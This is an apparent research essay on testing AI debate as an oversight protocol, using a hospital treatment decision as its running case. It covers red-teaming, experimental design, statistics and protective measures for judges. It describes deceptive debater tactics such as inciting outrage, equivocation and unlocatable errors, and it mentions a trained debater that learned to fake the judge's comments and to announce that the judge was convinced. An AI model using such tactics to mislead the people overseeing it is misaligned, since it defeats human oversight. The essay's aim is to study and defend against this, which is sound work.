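A test that included only outraged liars would find that error fell by 12 points. But error rises by 12 points when the outraged debater is telling the truth, so if the two situations are equally common, there is no benefit at all. If three-quarters of outraged debaters are lying, the benefit is

0.75 × 12 − 0.25 × 12 = 6 points.

The researcher should also test the instruction and the attack separately to see which causes judges' errors. Each truthful debater can write an angry version and a calm version with the same facts, to isolate the penalty for tone. If judges wrongly reject the angry version 36% of the time and the calm version 26%, the penalty is 10 percentage points. The researcher can also ask judges whether the hospital broke its promise and check their answers against the records. A judge who denies a documented promise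 because the debater sounds angry has made an error, whatever the judge decides about the treatment.

A conditional warning may reduce the penalty. *The smell of bias* reports three studies with 333 students. Students who were told that their judgements were biased and that they should correct for this did so in every condition. Those told to correct only if they thought something might be biasing them did so when the source of bias was obvious but not when it was subtle. A conditional warning might therefore spare some truthful debaters but let a well-disguised appeal through. *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) applies the model to jury instructions. The model implies that the judge's own theory of bias matters as much as the instruction's wording.

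It may be safer to have the judge restate each debater's claims about the trial in neutral words and check them against the report. The judge then doesn't have to guess how much to correct for tone. A researcher can compare this method with both kinds of warning, using angry debaters who lie and angry debaters who tell the truth.

### A ban on mentioning the judge's instructions

The obvious rule is to forbid debaters from mentioning the judge's instructions. This is easier to enforce in a written debate than in a courtroom, because software can check each speech and return any that breaks the rule before the judge sees it. Telling the judge afterwards to ignore a passage would be much less effective. Lawyers sometimes avoid asking for such an instruction because it can remind jurors of the evidence they are meant to ignore and suggest a use for it, as the legal texts cited by Wistrich and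 colleagues explain.

The ban would stop a debater from urging the judge to refuse an instruction, announcing it in advance or quoting it against an angry opponent. But a debater could still argue, without mentioning the instruction, that staying calm would make the judge complicit. It could also call its opponent hysterical, or admit a weakness of its own to seem honest. Trained debaters would probably find these alternatives, much as Google DeepMind's critic used capitals and bold type when it could no longer win by writing at length.

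Banning every remark about emotion or manipulation would go too far. In the experiment by Dolnik and colleagues, stealing thunder failed only because the opposing lawyer could point it out. A narrower rule would let debaters say that a passage gives no evidence for a claim, but not that an opponent is too angry to be believed. The honest debater could point out that a description of the child's suffering does not show whether deaths fell, and the liar could not use an honest opponent's anger to discredit that opponent's account of the trial.

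The ban does the most harm when an instruction really is slanted. Suppose it asks the judge to set aside sympathy for the child but doesn't mention sympathy for the ten people the programme is expected to save. The debater for the treatment would be unable to make a legitimate complaint. The designer should therefore show both debaters the instructions before they write their speeches and let them object in private.

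The judge should see only the final wording of the instruction. Steblay and colleagues found that evidence had more influence when lawyers contested it and the court then allowed it than when nobody contested it. Likewise, an open dispute might give an instruction too much weight or make the judge suspicious of it. If the designer rejects an objection, the hospital should receive a copy of the objection with the verdict, so that whoever acts on the verdict can consider it.

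To test the ban, a researcher can compare debates with no ban, a ban, and a ban that allows private objections. The researcher should run each version with both a fair instruction and a deliberately slanted one, and tell the debaters the rules before they write. Private objections should lead to a corrected instruction before the judge reads anything, so the researcher also needs to record how often debaters notice the slant and how often they object to fair wording. If the ban alone reduces error with the fair instruction but increases it with the slanted one, the designer should not use it without letting debaters object. The outraged debater should be telling the truth in half of these debates, because the ban could protect it from attacks on its tone or prevent it from explaining why the judge should not dismiss its anger.

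## Running the red-team experiment

Finding a tactic that nobody has thought of requires a red team, meaning people or AI models whose job is to make the protocol fail. A researcher who writes speeches to test a known tactic, such as pressing an angry judge to commit early, won't discover a new one. The experiment also needs enough judges to tell a real failure from chance, which is more than most debate experiments have had.

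### Choosing the adversaries

Human advocates know from experience what makes people angry, and they can explain afterwards why they chose each attack. They are a good choice for the first round, when the protocol may still have faults that anyone could find. But they write slowly, and a small team can try only a few ideas.

An AI model prompted to win can write hundreds of speeches in an afternoon, but how dangerous they are depends heavily on the model. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges at New York University questioned a single adviser about a story the judges had not read. Human advisers who lied fooled them 40% of the time. GPT-4, then a leading model, lied so badly that the judges were right more often when it lied (87%) than when it told the truth (74%). Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, did better in *This House Debates AI*,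 with a win rate of 51.2% over 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Neither result is strong evidence about debaters built on the models of late 2026.

A model prompted to lie may also argue only weakly for the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. A designer should read some of the liar's speeches to check that it is arguing for the wrong answer.

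A stronger adversary writes many drafts and submits the one that an AI judge finds most persuasive. This brings out tactics that the model uses only rarely. If 2% of its drafts contain a certain trick, the chance that at least one of 100 drafts contains it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Selecting drafts cannot reveal a tactic the model never produces. Selection also strengthens the honest debater. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that optimising both debaters for persuasiveness made judges better at identifying the truth, in debates about stories that only the debaters could read.

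Debaters trained to win can go further, because training rewards any tactic that works, even one the model was unlikely to try at first. Besides faking the judge's comments, the solver trained by Brown-Cohen and Kenton learned to announce that the judge was convinced. However, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as debaters practised against copies of themselves, so training does not always favour the liar. The main drawback of trained debaters is that they usually practise on an AI judge, and so learn its weaknesses instead of people's. If the hospital will use trained debaters, the red team should include them anyway, because no other adversary has had the same training.

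### Why human advocates may understate the threat

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, exchanged messages with a persuader and then rated it again. The persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

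The human debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. The researchers then gave 43 of the human debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. These debaters then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. In the first two experiments, no human persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

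The AI's lead seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. It wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied (r = 0.05).

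These conversations had no opponent, and they measured opinions about policy rather than errors of fact, so the 4.6 points don't carry over to a debate. The format also limited the human persuaders, because they could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. In a written debate with short speeches and no clock, a human red team might come much closer to an AI one in persuasiveness, but with long speeches it would probably be too weak.

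If human advocates defeat a delay before the verdict, the delay has a flaw that an AI debater could probably exploit too. But an AI debater might still succeed even if the human advocates fail.

### Letting the red team learn the protocol

The red team should receive the exact protocol, including the wording of any instruction, the length of the delay, the limits on speeches and what the judge will see just before voting. After each round, the researcher should show the red team the verdicts and the judges' reasons and let it rewrite its speeches. The honest debaters need the same information and chance to revise.

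A team at OpenAI worked this way in 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the team ran debates, tried harder to break any format that seemed to work, identified the cause of each failure, changed the rules and repeated the process. One debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other defended a worse one. A typical puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The early free-form debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

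In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano list the problems they found and the rules they introduced in response. Some of them were:

| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|
| Evaded questions and steered away from weak points | Each round takes up one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that added up to a false impression | The debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
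| Switched between meanings of a phrase | The opponent can question a copy of the debater that has not seen the later exchanges |
| Returned to the same dispute again and again | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next dispute |
| Built a long argument with an error nobody could locate | None found |

The meaning of "the iceberg" is an example of the third problem. A debater could count the trapped air as part of the iceberg only when that helped, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the difference between the two meanings.

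The repairs stopped at the last problem, which Barnes and Christiano illustrate with a liar who says that a very large number has no prime factors, because it has none below a certain value and none above it. The honest debater can prove that factors exist but cannot find them, and so cannot say which half of the claim is false. The liar can then claim that the honest proof must also contain an error somewhere. In the hospital debate, a liar might similarly offer a forty-step reanalysis of the trial. A red team that finds such a tactic has still produced a useful result, because the hospital then knows which kinds of argument the protocol cannot handle.

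The people who design a protocol may not be the best at breaking it. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (2020), Barnes sought outsiders who were good at deception and believed that a dishonest strategy should win. They would be hostile in the debates but help work out fair rules for the test. Barnes planned to start with a small pilot, which he expected to expose flaws in the experiment, and then recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

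Debaters need practice as much as motivation. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed studying debate with people in every role, but warned that if the debaters were chosen at random, honesty might win only because the liars had not yet learned to lie well. They suggested letting debaters practise against each other and keeping those who win most often.

The NYU experiment did much of this. Twelve of its 19 participants were undergraduates from the university's debate team, and leaderboards ranked people separately as judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of sessions with a single adviser. Michael and colleagues admit that strong dishonest strategies may exist that their debaters missed or gave up on too easily. The questions were about science-fiction stories, on which the judges had no strong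 views, so we can learn little about outrage from the result.

Their analysis of the wrong verdicts shows why the honest debater needs practice too. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, while rhetoric and style had swayed the judge in only 8%. If the honest debater is poorly prepared, a researcher could blame a protective measure for errors that better use of evidence would have prevented.

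### Preparing the cases and the comparison

According to Irving and Askell, a test question is good if the researcher knows the answer, the false answer is plausible, the debaters know more than the judge, and the judge can check some of the facts. Nothing apart from the arguments should reveal who is lying. Liars in the NYU debates often took longer to write, so the software showed the judge both speeches only after both debaters had finished.

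For the hospital, a suitable set of cases would be many different trials, each with its own report and its own choice between patients. Each side should again be the liar in half of the cases.

The debaters write one set of speeches for each case before they learn about the measure, and another after practising against judges who use it. Judges read one set or the other, with or without the measure. These four conditions are enough to calculate the adaptation loss, which is how much judges' error under the measure rises when informed debaters replace uninformed ones. The debaters need the same number of practice rounds before writing each set, so that extra practice can't explain the difference. Before the first set, they practise with judges who don't use the measure.

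The researcher also has to control who uses outrage. In half of the debates, only the debater for the child's treatment may appeal to moral anger, and in the other half only the debater for the programme may. Because each side is the liar in half of the cases, truthful debaters are angry as often as liars. Each case then has

2 (measure) × 2 (speeches) × 2 (source of outrage) × 2 (speaking order) = 16 versions.

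The researcher doesn't need enough judges to analyse all 16 conditions separately, because the main comparison averages over the source of outrage and the speaking order, which are varied so that neither distorts the result. A separate set of debates should let both sides use any tone, since an informed debater may prefer to stay calm.

Ideally, each judge would read only one debate, so that anger from one case can't affect the next. Judges should also be equally likely to finish whichever version they get. A ten-minute delay may drive away the most impatient judges, leaving calmer ones who would have done better even without it. One precaution is to have the judges without a delay do the same ten-minute task after their verdict, so that every session is equally long.

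Some judges will still drop out. In two of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, dropout differed between conditions, so they calculated the smallest advantage the AI could have if the missing participants had skewed the comparison, and found that it was still above zero. A test of a delay should include the same check.

Careless judges are a related problem. Liu and colleagues made judges spend a minimum time on each speech, and excluded 31 of 400 judges for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. In a test of outrage, some judges may skim because they are furious, and excluding them would hide the effect the experiment is meant to measure. It is safer to exclude people who fail a practice task before the debate, and to report the main result with and without any later exclusions.

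### Scoring a question that has no answer key

A researcher can learn something about how a judge chose between the child and the programme, even though nobody can mark the choice as right or wrong.

The most reliable method is still to embed a checkable fact, such as the trial's result, and count errors about it. The judge should also state a probability, because a bare verdict hides how close the debate was. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of such a protocol, and proposes the difference between the scores of truthful and deceptive agents instead. The NYU debates had a suitable score, the logarithm (base 2) of the probability that the judge gave to a debater's answer. If a judge gives the honest answer a probability of 90%, the honest debater leads by

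log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.2.

At 60%, the lead is only 0.6, although both verdicts count as correct. A measure could therefore leave the error rate unchanged while removing most of a debater's incentive to be honest.

This method's weakness is that it covers only the facts. An inflammatory speech could change many judges' minds about the child without causing any errors about the trial. Asking about the trial may also make judges read the report more carefully than they would in ordinary use.

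A second method is to keep the arguments the same and move the angry tone from one side to the other. Irving and Askell suggest this kind of test, based on an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés and randomly varied whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. Nobody knew which applicants deserved a reply, but most people would agree that the name should make no difference.

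Suppose 56% of judges choose the child's treatment when the debater arguing for it is angry, and 42% choose it when the other debater is angry. Switching which debater is angry then changes the result by 14 points. If the gap is 4 points with the measure in place, the measure has reduced the effect of tone by 10 points. If informed debaters bring the gap back up to 12, they have undone 8 of those 10 points.

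However, the gap would be zero for judges who always chose the programme or who tossed a coin. The method also assumes that tone carries no information, which is false when one side has good reason to be angry, such as a broken promise to the child. The researcher should use cases without such a grievance here and test justified outrage separately.

The remaining method compares the judges with people who have more time and better information, as Irving and Askell suggest for identifying good judges. A panel might have a week, the full trial report and a neutral summary of both sides' arguments. The researcher then counts how often ordinary judges reach the panel's verdict. Two panels should work separately so that the researcher can also measure how often they agree with each other. If they agree in only 80% of cases, a judge who agrees with one of them 75% of the time is doing about as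 well as anyone could.

A panel can share the judges' biases, though, and extra time does not reliably improve moral judgement. Panel members also have their own values, so a measure could appear to succeed because it moves judges towards the opinions of the people the researcher recruited. The factual error rate should therefore decide whether a measure passes. The other two scores can reveal problems that the factual error rate does not, but good results on them should not allow a measure to pass if it fails on factual errors.

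### How many judges

Suppose judges using the measure are wrong 30% of the time with uninformed debaters, and the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 38% with informed ones. The usual standards are a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of judges needed in each cell is approximately

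n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.38,

n = 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2356) / 0.0064 ≈ 546,

or about 550 judges per cell.

The part of the rise that is specific to the measure takes more judges to detect. It is an interaction, calculated from all four cells, so it includes the random variation in each. If judges without the measure are wrong 40% of the time with either set of speeches, then

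n = 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2356 + 0.2400 + 0.2400) / 0.0064 ≈ 1,134,

or about 1,130 per cell and 4,500 in total. With the 369 judges in the study of detective stories, each cell would have about 92, and the researcher could reliably detect only a rise of about 20 points.

Detecting small differences takes far more judges. Confirming a remaining benefit of two percentage points, such as an error rate of 38% rather than 40%, takes about 9,300 judges per cell. Few designers could afford that many. A realistic plan is to recruit enough judges to detect the smallest benefit that would justify the measure.

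All these figures assume that the verdicts are independent, but judges who read the same debate tend to make the same mistakes. If m judges read each debate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 11 judges per debate and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.5. The simple comparison then takes about 820 judges per cell and the interaction about 1,700. The researcher can estimate ρ from a pilot.

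Extra judges cannot fully make up for a shortage of debates. k debates provide at most as much information as k/ρ independent verdicts, however many people read them. With 20 debates per cell and ρ = 0.05, the limit is 400, fewer than the 546 needed for even the simple comparison. Adding cases therefore often helps more than adding judges. Liu and colleagues planned only five judges for each manipulated debate, but all 68 debates came from four stories. Using the same cases in every cell also helps, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out.

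The analysis also has to allow for repeated use of the same cases and debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues used a mixed model, which estimates how much results vary between individual persuaders and between the people they talk to. A version for the hospital experiment is

logit P(error) = a + bM + cI + dMI + case + debater,

where M is 1 if the judge uses the measure and I is 1 if the debaters are informed. If judges read more than one debate, the model needs a term for the judge as well. It should also let the effect of the measure vary from case to case, since a delay may help with some trials and not with others. The coefficient d is in log-odds, so the researcher should convert the result back into percentage points before comparing it with the benefit chosen in advance.

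### Screening drafts with AI judges

AI judges can screen the draft speeches first, so that thousands of human judges aren't given weak ones. The AI judges can reject drafts that break the rules or invent evidence, then rank the rest by how often each one leads to a wrong verdict.

But AI judges don't err in the same way as people. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate made human judges more accurate, but the results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, which used debates about COVID-19, AI judges given human-like backgrounds were more accurate than the human judges. A screen of this kind could therefore discard speeches that would have fooled a person.

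An AI judge also has no anger that fades during a ten-minute wait. It can show whether a speech misleads a judge who decides without a delay, but only human judges can show whether the speech still misleads after one. An accuracy prompt or self-distancing instruction is easier to screen because an AI judge can at least read it, but experimenters still need to check whether the AI judge reacts as a person would.

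The researcher can measure what the screen misses by showing people a random sample of the rejected drafts. If these mislead people about as often as the selected drafts do, the screen is no better than choosing at random.

Human judges should then test the selected drafts in two stages, because luck inflates the scores of the drafts that do best in the first. Suppose 20 drafts each mislead 30% of judges, and 20 judges read each one. By luck alone, the most successful draft will appear to mislead about half of its readers. A new group of judges should therefore read the best-scoring drafts, and the final estimate should use only their verdicts.

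### Stopping, the final test and debriefing

A researcher who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as the difference is significant will raise too many false alarms. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The plan should fix the number of judges in advance or set a stricter threshold for each early check. If the debaters can search the web, the researcher should register the plan privately and publish it only after the uninformed debaters have finished writing.

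The search for new attacks needs its own stopping rule. The OpenAI team set a demanding target for a whole protocol: judges should be right more than 90% of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes. A test of a single measure can end when the measure fails by a margin set in advance, or when the red team has gone several rounds without improving on its best speech.

If the red team goes a long time without improving, the measure may be strong or the red team may be weak. To find out which, the researcher can plant a fault in one version of the protocol, such as a rule that lets a debater see the judge's private notes, without telling the red team where it is. If the red team doesn't find the fault, its failure to defeat the real protocol is little evidence that the measure is strong.

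Repeated revision can also fit a protocol too closely to the adversaries who tested it. The researcher should keep some adversaries out of every earlier round, ideally including a model from a different developer and human advocates who have not met the other adversaries. They receive the full protocol and as much practice as the original red team had, then argue new cases before new judges. Each set of unseen adversaries can be used for only one final test, so if the designer changes the rules after seeing the result, the next final test needs a new set.

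Debriefing matters more here than in most experiments on judgement, because some participants will have read deliberate falsehoods about a medical trial in speeches written to make them angry. Michael and colleagues collected feedback after each debate and showed everyone the correct answer so that judges could learn from their mistakes. A researcher who wants judges to stay inexperienced should withhold the answers until after their last debate. In the debriefing, the researcher should show each false claim beside the correct figure, tell participants whether the hospital and the child were real, and explain what the speeches were designed to do.

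Before giving that explanation, the researcher can ask judges whether they guessed the experiment's purpose and whether they tried to follow the instruction. Liu and colleagues also waited until after the verdict to ask about bias, because asking earlier would have prompted judges to look for it.

The winning speeches need careful handling after the experiment, because a record of which speeches misled which judges could help someone train a more persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues faced the same risk with transcripts marked with their effect on opinion, which is partly why they published the measurements from their conversations but only 24 example transcripts. The researcher can publish error rates and general descriptions of the tactics, and give the full speeches only to people who need them to repair the protocol.

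## Repairing a protocol that fails

If a measure fails against the red team, its designer can close that particular gap, but trained debaters may soon find another. Some broader repairs, which can be used with any of the three measures, limit what debaters can prepare for or change how judges work and what they read. No one seems to have tested these repairs against debaters trained to exploit an angry judge, so the evidence comes largely from courts and mock juries.

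### Keeping the measure secret

A debater that doesn't know the judge will wait ten minutes can't plan for the wait. Keeping the wait secret takes almost no effort, and it may work well against a debater that could learn about it only by being told.

Training can give the secret away. Suppose that, before a judge who secretly waits, speeches that press for an early commitment win 60% of debates and other speeches win 50%. By the formula used earlier for the number of judges, a statistician would need about

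7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 384

debates with each kind of speech to detect the difference reliably. Training may include many thousands of debates, and it favours the winning speeches whether or not anyone works out why they win. Google DeepMind's solver learned to fake the judge's comments in this way, without instructions to do so.

The designer could instead train the debaters with a judge who doesn't use the measure, and add it only when the hospital needs a verdict. The rewards then don't reflect the measure, but the honest debater also never learns to use the wait, for example by suggesting which page of the trial report to read. The measure also stays secret only until someone publishes the protocol or uses the hospital's verdicts for further training. While it is secret, debaters can't object to a slanted instruction and outside experts can't check it.

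To test whether secrecy helps, a researcher can train two groups of debaters with the same judge, who uses the measure with both, and describe the measure to only one group. If both groups mislead new judges equally often, secrecy did not help.

### Choosing the measure at random

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. A designer can follow the same principle by telling debaters which measures are possible and how likely each is, then picking one at random only after they submit their last speeches.

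Suppose the designer has a delay and an accuracy prompt, and debaters can adapt to either one. Judges make these invented rates of error:

| Debaters adapted to | Delay | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The delay | 40% | 30% |
| The prompt | 28% | 38% |

If the designer always uses the delay, debaters adapt to it and error is 40%. Always using the prompt lowers error to 38%, so the prompt is the better single measure.

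Now let q be the share of debates with the delay. Error is

40q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 10q

against debaters adapted to the delay, and

28q + 38(1 − q) = 38 − 10q

against debaters adapted to the prompt. Raising q makes the first figure worse and the second better, so the worst case is lowest where they are equal:

30 + 10q = 38 − 10q, which gives q = 0.4.

Using the delay in 40% of debates therefore caps the error rate at 34%, whichever adaptation the debaters choose. That is four percentage points lower than always using the prompt, or 40 fewer wrong verdicts per 1,000 debates. With a ten-minute delay, it also requires about 67 hours of waiting per 1,000 debates, compared with 167 hours if every debate is delayed.

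Choosing the measure at random helps only if debaters have to choose which one to prepare for. A liar might open with a true but misleading claim about two of the trial's sites and press the judge to take a position on it. The judge would still accept the claim after an accuracy prompt, because it is true, and may still hold the position after a delay. If such speeches produced 37% error under both measures, no choice of q could bring error below 37%, and random choice would reduce it by only one percentage point. If they produced 38% under both, random choice would gain nothing.

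Debaters trained against a random mixture of measures will tend to find speeches like these, because training rewards whatever works on average. The designer therefore has to test debaters trained against the mixture, rather than rely on a table that combines results from two separate groups. Using both measures together is also worth testing, since a prompt given after every delay might do better than choosing one of the two at random.

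Choosing the procedure at random also makes the process less fair, because two families with similar cases could get different procedures and perhaps different verdicts. The hospital should record each draw and refuse to repeat it when someone dislikes the result.

### Checklists and written reasons

Another approach is to make it harder for a judge to decide based on anger alone. Courts do something similar when a legal test lists several factors that the judge must weigh. In medicine, Ramnarayan and colleagues reported in 2006 that an online reminder system for doctors cut unsafe diagnostic workups from 45.2% to 32.7%.

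A form for the hospital debate might ask for the total number of deaths among treated and untreated patients, and the report page that gives it. Software could keep the verdict page closed until the judge has answered. But a poor form could do harm. Overlapping questions lead the judge to count the same point twice, and judges who apply legal tests sometimes rely on a few factors and ignore the rest.

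Judges can also write reasons, and it seems to matter whether they do so before or after deciding. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, gave Chinese judges a case about a poor man who injured someone while taking his pregnant wife to hospital by motorcycle. The law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. Of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 awarded the full amount, compared with 14 of the 44 who decided first. Those who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions (56% against 69%). Liu suggests that the judges who decided first had convinced themselves that their decisions were right.

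Applying the law strictly isn't the same as being accurate. Another of Liu's experiments is closer to the problem of outrage. Judges decided whether a defendant had acted in self-defence or committed manslaughter, and some read an irrelevant description implying that he was a corrupt official. Judges who decided straight away treated the apparently corrupt defendant significantly more harshly, while those who wrote reasons first showed much less of this bias. In a further test, the added detail was a criminal record, which the law told judges to consider, and writing reasons did not reduce its effect. A debate designer likewise wants to reduce the influence of irrelevant anger without reducing the influence of relevant facts.

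A compulsory one-minute pause worked about as well as writing reasons, so a protocol that already has a ten-minute delay may gain little from adding written reasons. The designer should test the combination before asking every judge to write. The later published version, Liu's *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), also found that delegating the writing to someone else reinforced bias, so a hospital should be wary of letting an AI model draft the judge's reasons.

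A judge can give good reasons for a biased verdict. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges could justify biased decisions by interpreting legal standards strategically, denying causation or drawing different conclusions from the facts. A debater that has seen the form could make a biased verdict easier to justify by supplying an answer to every question on it. To test for this, a researcher can show the form to some debaters before they write and count how often judges repeat the debaters' wording. Requiring figures and page numbers from the trial report makes copying less useful.

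Requiring written reasons may work better for the disputed trial than for the moral choice. In experiments McMackin and Slovic published in 2000, people who had to give reasons estimated the length of the Amazon more accurately but were worse at predicting which advertisements others would prefer. Katz and Zamir (2025) explain in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* that legal scholars expect written reasons to make judges follow formal rules more strictly, although a rule can conflict with what seems fair. A judge who has to write might favour the programme because "ten is more than one" is easy to write down, and give too little weight to a broken promise.

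Teaching judges how to assess evidence may help more than a form alone. A mock-jury study with 411 participants compared a basic instruction about eyewitness memory with one that trained jurors in the subject. The training improved jurors' knowledge more and helped them apply it to the case. For the hospital, a short lesson could use an unrelated trial to show why results from two sites may differ from the total. Debaters would then have a reason to mislead in some other way, so the lesson should also teach judges to look for the full comparison in general.

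### Making judges answer for their verdicts

Judges might control their anger better if they expected to explain their verdict to someone. In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) showed people either a video clip that made them angry or a neutral one. The participants then judged who was responsible for harm, in what seemed to be a separate study. Some were anonymous, and others expected to answer for their judgements. Liu cites this experiment as evidence that having to give reasons reduces the influence of irrelevant emotion.

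In a related experiment published in 1999, anger at a serious crime affected people's judgements of unrelated harm only if they knew that the criminal had gone unpunished. People who saw a suitable punishment were just as angry, but their anger did not affect those judgements. A judge in the hospital debate may similarly let anger about a broken promise affect their view of what the trial found, because the hospital has faced no consequences. Letting the judge formally record the broken promise first might reduce this effect, but it might also commit the judge to a side, as an interim verdict can, so the researcher should try both orders.

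An audience does not always change decisions. Liu asked judges to decide an insurance claim for a man who had died doing something heroic but reckless. Some were told that law students would discuss their decision and reasons without knowing who had written them. Sixteen of these 25 judges ordered full compensation, compared with 18 of the 29 who had heard nothing about students. The groups were small. Review by colleagues might have more effect, because an anonymous judge has little to fear from students.

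The audience matters too. Lerner and Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people are more self-critical when they learn, before deciding, that they must answer to a well-informed audience that has a legitimate reason to ask and whose views they don't know. If they know those views, they may simply give the answer the audience wants. A debater could exploit this by assuring the judge that any reviewer would be appalled at the hospital.

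The designer can make that harder by choosing reviewers at random after the verdict and telling judges that the reviewers will examine how they used the evidence. Reviewing only one verdict in ten would limit the work, and every judge would still have to prepare for a possible review. The test should compare reviewers with unknown views, reviewers known to favour the child, and no reviewers at all, using speeches by debaters that know about the review.

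### Panels of judges

A hospital could also use several judges. Carro and colleagues tested this with questions on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules. Roughly half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general subject. Each chose between a true and a false statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single AI adviser, and then chose again. The study collected 507 human judgements in all. These were the main rates of accuracy:

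| Procedure | Before | After the debate or adviser | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | none held |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | none held |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | none held |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | none held |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

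The improvements for one judge and for both kinds of vote were statistically significant. Among judges who voted alone, debate moved 20.7% from a wrong answer to a right one and 4.3% from a right answer to a wrong one. The single adviser raised judges' confidence from 57% to 73% but did not make them more accurate. In another version, judges answered a different question on the same subject after the debate and were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

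Most of the improvement in the voting rows comes from the debate. Carro and colleagues formed the 72 groups of three afterwards, from people who had read the same debate, so the before and after figures don't isolate the effect of voting. In the pooled data from debate and discussion, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. If three such judges erred independently, a majority would be right

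0.613³ + 3 × 0.613² × 0.387 ≈ 66.7%

of the time. The actual figure of 62.5% would make sense if people who read the same debate tend to make the same mistakes. But with 72 groups it could easily be ten points too high or too low, and the advantage of weighting votes by confidence is just as uncertain.

Confidence was a useful signal in these debates. Among judges who were at least 75% confident afterwards, 74.0% were right. But the questions gave people little to be angry about. In the mock murder trial described earlier, jurors who felt more outrage were more confident of the defendant's guilt. Weighting votes by confidence could therefore give the angriest judges the most influence, and reward debaters for making their supporters feel certain. Counting votes equally is safer unless a test with angry judges shows that the confident ones are still right more often.

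Discussion did not help the human judges in this study, and other research suggests it could make an angry panel more extreme. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. After discussion, the juries' punitive awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had favoured beforehand. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the increase to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that jurors who want a larger sum can make the more persuasive case. Discussion also made the awards more erratic. When people instead rated how severe a punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

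These juries had no correct answer to find, so the results don't show that discussion made them less accurate. But a panel that starts out angry at the hospital could easily become angrier by talking. Private votes avoid this and take less time.

Weaker AI judges gained little from panels. To create disagreement, Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs in their instructions. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, and confidence-weighted accuracy rose from 52.5% to 55.3%. Neither change was significant, and panels of seven did no better. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. More than half of the judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer, and in panels of identical models, judges with the right answer switched more often than judges with the wrong one.

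Discussion did help panels of seven judges that mixed models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personal backgrounds written into their instructions, so either kind of diversity could explain the gain.

A panel may still make the result depend less on which AI model the designer chooses. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which adapts methods from wargaming to AI judges, found that replacing a single judge with another model changed the outcome for 7.9% of 378 submissions, while removing one judge from a panel of four changed 3.8% of outcomes. But removing one of four judges is a smaller change than replacing the only judge. The researchers did not try replacing one panel member with a fifth model, which would be a fair comparison.

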